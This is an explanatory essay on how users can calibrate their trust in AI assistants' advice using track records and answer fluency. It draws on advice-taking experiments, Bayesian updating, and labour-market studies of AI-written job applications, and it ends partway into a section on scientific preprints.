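# Calibrated trust in AI advice: track record and fluency as guides to accuracy

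## What it means to trust an adviser to the right degree

Trust in AI advice is calibrated when it matches the accuracy of the advice, so that it is high where an assistant is usually right and low where it is often wrong. The idea comes from engineers and psychologists who studied how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, long before chat assistants existed. It now matters to anyone who asks an AI assistant for facts or recommendations and has to decide whether to act on the reply, usually without an expert to consult.

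A patient who has just started simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks an AI assistant whether to give up grapefruit juice. The assistant says the juice is harmless as long as the patient drinks it in the morning and takes the tablet at night. A day later the patient asks again in different words, and the assistant says to avoid grapefruit altogether, because it slows the breakdown of the drug and lets it build up in the blood. Both replies are four tidy sentences long, name the enzyme involved, and contain no hedges. Only the second is correct, but the patient has to choose between them and can't tell from the writing which one is right.

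The quality of the prose stays even because of how these systems write. The language model behind an assistant uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of human writing, then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated. The form of a good explanation recurs across millions of documents, while a particular fact may appear in only a handful, so a model that has learned the fact badly can still produce a sentence of the right form. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, treat such plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, as inherent in systems that work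 by the probabilities of token sequences.

The patient can judge by the assistant's track record and its fluency. The track record is which of its past answers are known to have been right or wrong, whether from the patient's own tally or from published tests. Fluency is how smooth, well formed and easy to follow an answer is, whether or not it is true. In the grapefruit case neither settles the choice, because the same assistant wrote both replies and wrote them equally well. But the patient does know that one of them is wrong, which they could not have learned from a single reply.

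### Trust and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both a feeling and an action, but research on advice distinguishes trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, call this a dominant definition in the field. Reliance means acting on advice or adopting it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to action if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on systems they distrust when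 they have no alternative.

People can easily confuse how likely an answer is to be correct with how ready they are to act on it. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, one respondent wrote of ChatGPT, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put the figure at 70 to 80% when the answer has to be correct. Since the stakes don't affect the chance that an answer is correct, the lower figure reflects the respondent's reduced readiness to act on it.

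Love and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and the trust they reported differed substantially from how they used its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations capture what users type next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

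Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See, who use the older terms misuse and disuse, give examples of each from industry. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

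Both terms describe single decisions judged in hindsight, so a sensible policy can still produce some overreliance. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone, an assistant is right 90% of the time, and the user cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Accepting every answer gives 90% accuracy. If the user instead rejects three answers in ten at random and relies on their own judgement for those, overreliance falls, but accuracy also falls, to 81% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%). Raees and Papangelis would still not call accepting everything appropriate reliance, because the definition they adopt requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That standard is demanding, and a good average record does not show people which answers are correct.

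### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated user is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists often call it sensitivity, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses that term when it distinguishes the two. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers, eight of them right, and two users, Ana and Ben, each rate their confidence in every answer.

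| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Ana's confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ben's confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Ana's calibration is perfect, but she has no discrimination, because she gives every answer the same 80%. If she has time to check only two answers with a pharmacist, she has to pick them at random, and her chance of picking both errors is 1 in 45. Ben checks the two answers he doubts most and catches both errors. His percentages are still poorly calibrated, since all of his 60% answers were right and all of his 40% answers were wrong. Someone who learns how Ben uses the scale can correct for that, but no correction to Ana's 80% would show which of her answers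 are wrong.

The same two properties apply to the confidence that an assistant states in its own answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case, a respondent who puts 99% on every wrong answer but still separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly. Such poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, whereas a score with no discrimination is uninformative. Models' calibration and discrimination vary by task, and people are not a gold standard for either. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which people and models both tended to be overconfident on the same task and could reach a similar degree of discrimination.

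Lee and See apply calibration to whole machines. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. In their terms, resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Trust is more specific when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A user whose trust is specific might let an assistant shorten a letter but doubt its advice on drug interactions.

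An overall track record can bring a user to Ana's position once the user has seen enough answers to estimate the 80%. To do better, the user needs a cue that varies from one answer to the next, such as a track record broken down by subject or the fluency of each answer. Fluency is the easiest to observe, so it matters a great deal whether wrong answers read worse than right ones.

### How researchers measure advice-taking

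Most experiments on advice follow a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. When the answers are numbers, the researcher can compute the weight on advice, which is the shift towards the advice divided by the distance to it:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

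In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and then gave them the advice "163 pounds". A participant who first guesses 143 and then moves to 151 has covered 8 of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, which gives a score of 0.4 on a measure called "weight on advice". A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

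Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error, so the usual target for the weight of advice from one adviser of equal ability is 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a lower average, 0.39. The average was 0.32 when descriptions of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when they were neutral and 0.48 when they suggested high quality. These figures show how people respond to descriptions of an adviser. They don't show how well people respond to accuracy itself, because Bailey and colleagues could code the real accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effects and left it out of their main model.

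Averages also conceal what individuals do. Love and colleagues give the example of a person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. This person's mean score is 0.3, although they never compromised. Earlier work that plotted the distribution of scores found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of strategies. Researchers typically record a move away from the advice as 0, the score for ignoring it, so the measure misses people who take advice as a reason to believe the opposite.

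When a question has one right and one wrong option, researchers can measure reliance more simply, by counting how often people switch answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure to chatbots this way. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the model which side to argue, so they could set its track record over the first four conversations and observe reliance in the fifth. In one transcript the assistant is right four times in a row and then talks the participant out of a correct answer, so the participant faces the grapefruit problem with an adviser that has a good record.

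### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, researchers studied trust in simpler advisers, mainly statistical models that produce a single number. Two well-known papers appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people treat a statistical model after seeing it make forecasts. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts alongside the true results: their own forecasts, the model's, or both. A control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

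The model was the better forecaster in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97% larger in the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the drop remained statistically significant among people who had watched the model beat the human. Seeing a human forecaster err did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

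Some of the lost confidence was a correction, but better-calibrated beliefs do not guarantee better reliance. In the largest study, participants who had seen neither forecaster perform expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the correct figure was 6. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected about 15, which was closer to the truth, yet they were less likely to bet on the model, even though it was the better forecaster. Even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

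Logg and colleagues gave participants the same advice under different labels. In the photograph experiment, with 202 participants, the average weight on advice was 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to advice attributed to other people.

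Timing explains much of the apparent conflict. Logg's participants took an algorithm's advice before seeing it make any mistakes, whereas Dietvorst's participants rejected a model after seeing it make some. Those who had not seen Dietvorst's model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. The studies also differed in what participants could choose instead of the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing any past performance, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's high opinion of their own judgment.

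People who prefer an algorithm's advice may still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the algorithm's advice as drawing on 314 people's estimates and the human advice as coming from one person. By their benchmark, participants should have given the algorithm's advice a weight near 1 and the single person's advice a weight of 0.5, but they gave them 0.34 and 0.24. Although participants gave the algorithm more weight, they lost more accuracy by underusing its advice than by underusing the person's.

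Later syntheses find that the preference varies with the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the domain and with how researchers labelled the AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which concluded that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment.

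It is unclear how far the older results apply to chat assistants. People can see that a statistical model was off by four ranks as soon as the true figure appears, but the grapefruit patient may never learn which reply was wrong. Ryser and colleagues questioned 187 users of language models about hallucinations, and 49% said their trust had not changed, while 31% described a significant loss. These are self-reported attitudes, and some of the loss probably came from the survey itself, which showed respondents an example of a hallucination.

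## Theory: what a track record tells a user

A user asks an assistant 20 questions, later learns the correct answers, and finds that 18 of the replies were right. Probability theory puts the chance that the next reply is right slightly below the obvious estimate of 18 in 20, or 90%. The derivation shows what the user has to assume in order to predict the accuracy of the next reply from past ones.

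### Updating on a tally

Let p be the assistant's accuracy, the share of such questions it would answer correctly in the long run. Before seeing any answers, the user might treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones in a given order is p^18 × (1 − p)^2. By Bayes' theorem, the user multiplies the starting weight of each value of p by this chance, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An accuracy of 0.9 ends up with about six times its original weight, while an accuracy of 0.5 loses nearly all of its weight.

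The chance that the next answer is right is the average of p under the new weights:

P(next answer right) = ∫ p^19 (1 − p)^2 dp ÷ ∫ p^18 (1 − p)^2 dp = 19/22 ≈ 86%

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integral of p^a (1 − p)^b over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so most factors cancel, leaving 19/22. For r right answers out of m, the same steps give (r + 1)/(m + 2). *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces this formula to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and follows two centuries of argument about it.

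The formula adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the tally. A user who has seen no answers starts at 50%, then moves to 67% after one right answer and 75% after two. The imaginary answers matter less as real ones accumulate, so 180 right out of 200 gives 89.6%, close to the observed 90%. After 18 right out of 20, the user can be 95% sure only that the accuracy is between about 70% and 97%.

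The derivation also assumes that every answer has the same chance of being right and that the order of right and wrong answers doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability. Laplace used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1, and Zabell thinks he may have been ridiculed more for that than for anything else he wrote. Sunrises are not independent draws with an unknown probability, and an assistant's answers may not fit the assumption either. If both of its errors came in the last three answers, something has probably changed, and 86% is too high.

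### Which past answers count

Suppose 15 of the 20 questions asked for document summaries and the other five were about tax. The assistant got every summary right and two of the tax questions wrong.

| Past answers | Right | Estimate for the next answer | 95% range for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 of 20 | 19/22 = 86% | 70–97% |
| Summaries | 15 of 15 | 16/17 = 94% | 79–100% |
| Tax questions | 3 of 5 | 4/7 = 57% | 22–88% |

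For a user with a new tax question, 86% is the wrong estimate because it averages over a mix of tasks, three quarters of which were summaries. The 57% estimate is based on more relevant answers but far fewer of them, which is why its range is so wide.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem. A question about deducting the cost of a home office belongs with tax questions, but also with questions about rules that change from year to year and questions about one country's law. Each group has its own record and gives its own estimate. Narrower groups resemble the new question more closely but contain fewer past answers, and no calculation determines how narrow the group should be. The narrowest group, this exact question, usually contains no past answers, so the formula returns 50%. Chance could also produce a split like this one. If the assistant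 were equally good at both tasks, both errors would fall among the five tax questions one time in 19. That is fair evidence of a real difference, though it is weaker if the user thought of the split only after seeing where the errors were.

Because AI ability is uneven, the choice of reference class matters, and people's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to it. Agentic systems that can finish a day's programming can still fail at something a child could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests leading models on elementary tasks, such as identifying colours, and finds that models from several companies fail some tasks that are easy for people. A user who assumes that an assistant good at hard questions will be reliable on easy ones is using the wrong reference class.

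Even rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested a range of models on paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model's average accuracy over the paraphrases was close to its accuracy on the original wording. But the share of questions it got right under every wording was lower, and the share it got right under at least one wording was higher. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear. So one correct answer does not guarantee another when the user asks the question again, as the grapefruit patient found.

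Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to show how an average can mislead even someone who knows it exactly. The pylons stand for questions an AI model has learned to answer. Between them the model interpolates, and the planks sag more on longer spans. If the bridge alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing it spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would therefore wrongly judge the bridge safe from the 5-metre figure. In Gans's full model, the pylons stand at random intervals, and the gap around a user's question is on average twice as long as the average gap.

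Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while headline scores improve. A walker who can see the pylons does much better. They can cross only the short spans, so they get some use from a bridge that nobody should cross blind. But learning where the pylons are takes a long time when questions differ in many ways.

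The bridge result depends on an evaluator who gives every span equal weight. A user's own tally does not have that bias, because it samples questions at the rate the user asks them. However, the tally can mislead when the mix of questions changes. In the weeks before a tax deadline, half of this user's questions might be about tax. The expected accuracy would then be about 76%, but the user could not tell this from the overall figure of 86%.

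### Short records without errors

A clean record looks more reassuring than it should. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time will still give 30 right answers in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). When some surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave them a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 30 answers without an error, the upper limit for the assistant's error rate is therefore about 10%.

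With a uniform prior, the best single estimate of the error rate is lower, at 1/32, or about 3%. Even so, the chance that the next 30 answers will all be right too is 31/61, barely better than even, according to a formula that Zabell discusses.

These figures depend heavily on the prior, because a record with no errors is weak evidence of how rare errors are. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared several priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance. After ten clean trials, the upper limit ranged from close to zero to 24% depending on the prior. They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. For example, a user might know that the assistant scored 80% on a published test of tax questions, and decide to count this as ten answers of their own. Adding 8 right and 2 wrong to the record of 3 right and 2 wrong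 gives 11/15, or 73%, compared with 57% under the uniform prior. How much weight the test deserves depends on how closely its questions resemble the user's.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate, which implies a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The average of their updated distribution, 1 in 14,000, implies a 5.3% chance, so the cautious estimate of the test's error rate made the disorder look less likely. They conclude that a decision about one case should use the average.

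### Errors the user never notices

So far the user has known which answers were wrong. Suppose instead that the assistant is right 94% of the time and the user catches a third of its errors. Of every 100 answers, six are wrong, the user notices two, and the assistant appears to be 98% accurate. A longer record only makes the user more confident in the wrong figure. Dividing the visible error rate by the share of errors caught would give the true error rate (2% ÷ 1/3 = 6%), but few users know that share.

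The effect on a clean record is larger. If the assistant got 20% of its summaries wrong and the user caught every error, they would see 15 clean summaries in a row only 3.5% of the time. If they caught a third of the errors, they would see that 36% of the time. With the same uniform prior and a third of errors caught, the expected error rate after 15 clean summaries is 17.5%, about three times the 5.9% implied by the table. People are also likely to catch different shares of errors in different subjects. A tax office may write back about a mistake, while a summary that leaves out an important clause looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the original. Part of the difference between 94% and 57% could therefore come from how many of the errors the user noticed in each subject.

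Even people who know the work well can lack feedback. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 field experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools than without, but afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. The result is weak evidence about today's tools, but it shows that a person can use an adviser for weeks and still be wrong about whether it helps or hinders them.

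Late feedback causes a different problem, because it may concern a model the user no longer has. If a tax authority questions a return a year after the user filed it, the company behind the assistant may have replaced the model by then. An update need not improve everything. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how reliably models answer across different wordings of a request, and reports that a change of model can redistribute ability in ways that a score based on one wording conceals. One reasonable response is to keep the old record but discount it. If each old answer counts as half an answer, 18 of 20 becomes 9 of 10. This lowers the estimate only from 86% to 83%, but new answers now change it more. If the updated assistant gets three of its first five questions right, the estimate falls to 13/17, or 76%, compared with 22/27, or 81%, if the old record had kept its full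 weight.

### Whether a novice can score an expert

Philosophers have long discussed the problem of unnoticed errors. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a modern version, in which a layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

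Goldman himself raises the objection that scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing which of them were right, which a novice by definition can't tell. A patient who could mark the assistant's answers on drug interactions would not need to ask it about them.

He replies that whether a novice can assess a statement depends on when and where the novice is. In 2000, almost nobody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to. Similarly, a car owner may not know what will fix the engine but can hear that it runs after the mechanic has fixed it. When someone repeatedly gives answers that novices cannot assess at the time and that later prove right, novices can infer that the person has some knowledge or method they lack. Luck is a poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers,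 as when a doctor picks one medicine from all those available.

The reply works well for some uses of an assistant. A programmer can see whether the code runs, and a traveller finds out whether the train left at the time the assistant gave. It works less well for advice whose result is delayed, rare or hard to attribute. A patient who drinks grapefruit juice with simvastatin and feels fine has not learned that the juice is safe, because the combination raises the risk of harm without harming everyone who takes it. Goldman accepts that his method has limits and points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

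He does suggest two ways of extending a small stock of verified success. People trained by a proven expert probably share some of that expertise, and a proven expert can vouch for others. Neither applies neatly to an assistant. Its success at repairing code doesn't show that its tax advice is accurate, as the split record showed. However, a user can ask a proven expert to mark a sample of the assistant's answers, which gives the user a track record they could not have compiled alone.

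Asking a second assistant is easier, but according to Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts, a second opinion adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. If a second assistant repeats 90% of the first one's right answers and also 90% of its wrong ones, perhaps because both learned from the same mistaken web pages, its agreement adds no evidence. If it repeats 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, agreement is three times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. With this likelihood ratio of 3, agreement raises the odds that a tax answer is right from 4:3 to 12:3, or from a probability of 57% to 80%.

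### When to check an answer

An estimate of accuracy becomes useful when the user has to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first. If a check always finds an error, and finds it in time to prevent the harm, the rule is simple:

check when (chance of error) × (loss if wrong) > (cost of checking)

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $100 and checking an answer costs $10. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. For a summary, the chance of error is 1/17, so the expected loss is about $5.90 and the user should accept the answer. For a tax question, the chance is 3/7, so the expected loss is about $43 and the user should check. A user who relied on the overall record would expect to lose about $13.60 on every unchecked answer, and so would check them all. Over another 15 summaries and 5 tax questions, checking everything would cost $200, checking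 nothing would cost about $303, and checking only the tax answers would cost about $138.

A real check is less dependable than that. If it finds only half the errors, it has half the benefit, though at 21 it is still worthwhile on the tax questions. A check can also lead a user to drop a correct answer.

The decision to accept the summaries is easier to overturn. A cautious user who took the upper limit from the rule of three, 3/15 or 20%, would check them, though Winkler and colleagues argue for using the average instead. But if this user catches only a third of the errors in summaries, the average is 17.5%, and checking is worthwhile even by that measure. The share of errors the user notices matters more here than the choice of formula.

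When the stakes are high, a user's own record of an AI's answers is rarely long enough to justify skipping a check. If a wrong answer about a medicine would cost 10,000 and a call to the pharmacist costs 10, the user should call unless the chance of error is below 0.1%. A user who starts from a uniform prior would have to verify 999 answers in a row, all of them right, to estimate the chance of error that low.

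Another drawback of the rule is that a user who stops checking also stops learning how accurate the summaries are. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which shows that people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify its decisions selectively and explore too little. Checking one summary in ten at random would add an average cost of 1 per summary, but it would keep the record growing and help show how many errors the user had been missing.

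Overestimating an AI's accuracy can do more harm than underestimating it. In the example, a user who wrongly trusts the tax answers loses 33 on each one (43 less the 10 saved), while a user who needlessly checks summaries loses about 4. Qi and Wang find a larger asymmetry in a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects done with an AI. Workers who underestimate the AI still gain as it improves, but more slowly. Those who overestimate it cut their own effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output.

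### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

Researchers who study advice-taking see which advice people accepted and have to work out what went wrong. The usual definition, which Raees and Papangelis adopt, is that people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This can give a confusing diagnosis. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to studies in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed its advice more often. Yet the researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance under the usual definition.

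Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by judging how often a person relies on the AI separately from when they do. Their set-up resembles the judge-advisor system, except that the person's final answer must be either their own or the AI's. The person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they pick the AI's answer. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible in the case, and always picks the likelier one. A person overrelies if their level is above this and underrelies if it is below, so accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove either.

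Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 90% of the 60 routine questions but only 30% of the 40 unusual ones.

| When the user takes the assistant's answer | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 34 |
| Always | 66 |
| On all 60 routine questions only | 82 |
| On all 60 routine questions and 10 unusual ones | 78 |
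| On 45 routine questions and 25 unusual ones | 60 |

The ideal decision-maker gets 82 answers right. Someone who knows only the overall record can do no better than always follow the assistant, which gets 66 right, so telling the two kinds of question apart can add up to 16 correct answers. The user in the last row overrelies, following the assistant 70 times when the ideal is 60. Someone who follows it 70 times can get at most 78 right. Of the 22 correct answers this user loses relative to the ideal, 4 are therefore due to relying too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 18 are due to relying on the assistant for the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the 16 answers that telling the questions apart can add, to compare studies with different tasks.

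Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did rely on it more than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. In the third experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' judgments, so the experiment was a poor test of whether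 people and AI can do better together.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. This raises the reference class problem again, because when nearly every case is unique, there is no group of identical cases from which to compute the chance that the AI is right. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the observed results as the true probabilities, which can set the ideal too high. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which tends to set the ideal too low, and reached the same conclusions. Their method also can't distinguish people misjudging the AI from people misjudging their own ability, although the remedies would differ.

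The framework also requires people to have their own answer before they see the assistant's. The grapefruit patient had none, so there was no disagreement to measure, and the patient had to decide whether to act on the reply or call a pharmacist.

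## Theory: when good writing is evidence of accuracy

A patient who has no answer of their own and no tally to go by still has the text of the reply. How far good writing should raise their confidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a feature appears in right answers than in wrong ones:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with the feature

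The user multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio, following Bayes' theorem. The table compares a human adviser with an AI assistant, each right 70% of the time. The figures in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| | Human adviser | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers that are fluent | 80% | 99% |
| Share of wrong answers that are fluent | 40% | 97% |
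| Likelihood ratio of a fluent answer | 2 | 1.02 |
| Confidence after a fluent answer | 82% | 70.4% |
| Confidence after a clumsy answer | 44% | 44% |
| Share of all answers that are clumsy | 32% | 1.6% |

For the human adviser, a ratio of 2 means that a fluent answer raises the odds of being correct from 7:3 to 14:3, or from 70% to 82%. A fluent answer from the assistant barely changes the odds, because nearly all of its wrong answers are fluent too. A clumsy answer is equally strong evidence of error from either adviser, but about one in three of the human's answers is clumsy, compared with about one in 60 of the assistant's.

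The second row is easy to overlook. Someone who remembers how well the assistant's correct answers read has learned only the 99%, but calculating the ratio also requires the 97%. People can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a user notices that the human adviser's answer is grammatical, well organised and assured, and gives each feature a ratio of 2. Multiplying by all three raises the odds to 56:3, or 95%. That would be correct if the features occurred independently. If they all come from one habit of careful writing, together they provide little more evidence than any one of them, and confidence should stay near 82%.

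### Writing as a costly signal

Readers could use fluency to tell good advisers from bad ones because writing well about a subject took knowledge and effort. The economist Michael Spence set out the general argument in 1973. Suppose a pharmacist can write a clear page on drug interactions in half an hour, but someone who has to learn the subject first needs two days. If the page earns its author half a day's pay, only the pharmacist will write it. A reader who knows no pharmacology can then infer from the page that its author does. This inference depends on the difference in the time the two writers need. If everyone could write the page in half an hour, everyone would, and the reader could no longer infer that its author knew pharmacology.

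A language model can produce the page in seconds for either adviser. When the assistant is the adviser, a false page is no harder to produce than a true one. In theory, the likelihood ratio for good writing should therefore fall towards 1. Researchers have tested this on two large collections of text that people wrote, some with AI and some without.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

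In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They compared letters from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded about 1.6 million of the letters from 0 to 18. Most of the points were for tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. The rest were for general qualities, including clear English and a professional tone. Letters copied almost word for word from one of the applicant's earlier applications lost all their tailoring points.

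Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on the application letter improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Among the freelancers hired, those whose letters scored three points higher (about one standard deviation) were also about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. For jobs posted after late March 2024, a letter one standard deviation better helped only as much as a $15 price cut, and the score no longer predicted five-star completion.

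Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Letters from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among applicants who used the tool, those who spent longer on an application got lower scores. Time spent on an application still predicted a good result once the freelancer had the job, but employers could no longer tell from the letter how long the applicant had spent.

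The result supports the theory, though it concerns tailoring more than fluency. When Galdin and Silbert separated the two sets of points, they found that employers before ChatGPT would pay for tailoring but put no detectable value on the general qualities. Smooth prose may never have been worth much on this website, because an applicant could polish one letter and send it to a hundred employers. Polish alone therefore showed little about the effort behind any one application.

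Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined what employers did instead, using 5.8 million applications from the same website in the months around the launch of the writing tool. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post, and counted a callback when the employer opened a private conversation. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which were which. Meanwhile, the correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. Employers had moved from relying on the writing to relying on the track record, which could put newcomers, who have none, at a disadvantage.

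### Scientific manuscripts

For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They estimated which ones a language model had helped write by comparing the words in each abstract with those in older human abstracts and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They then checked which of the preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024.

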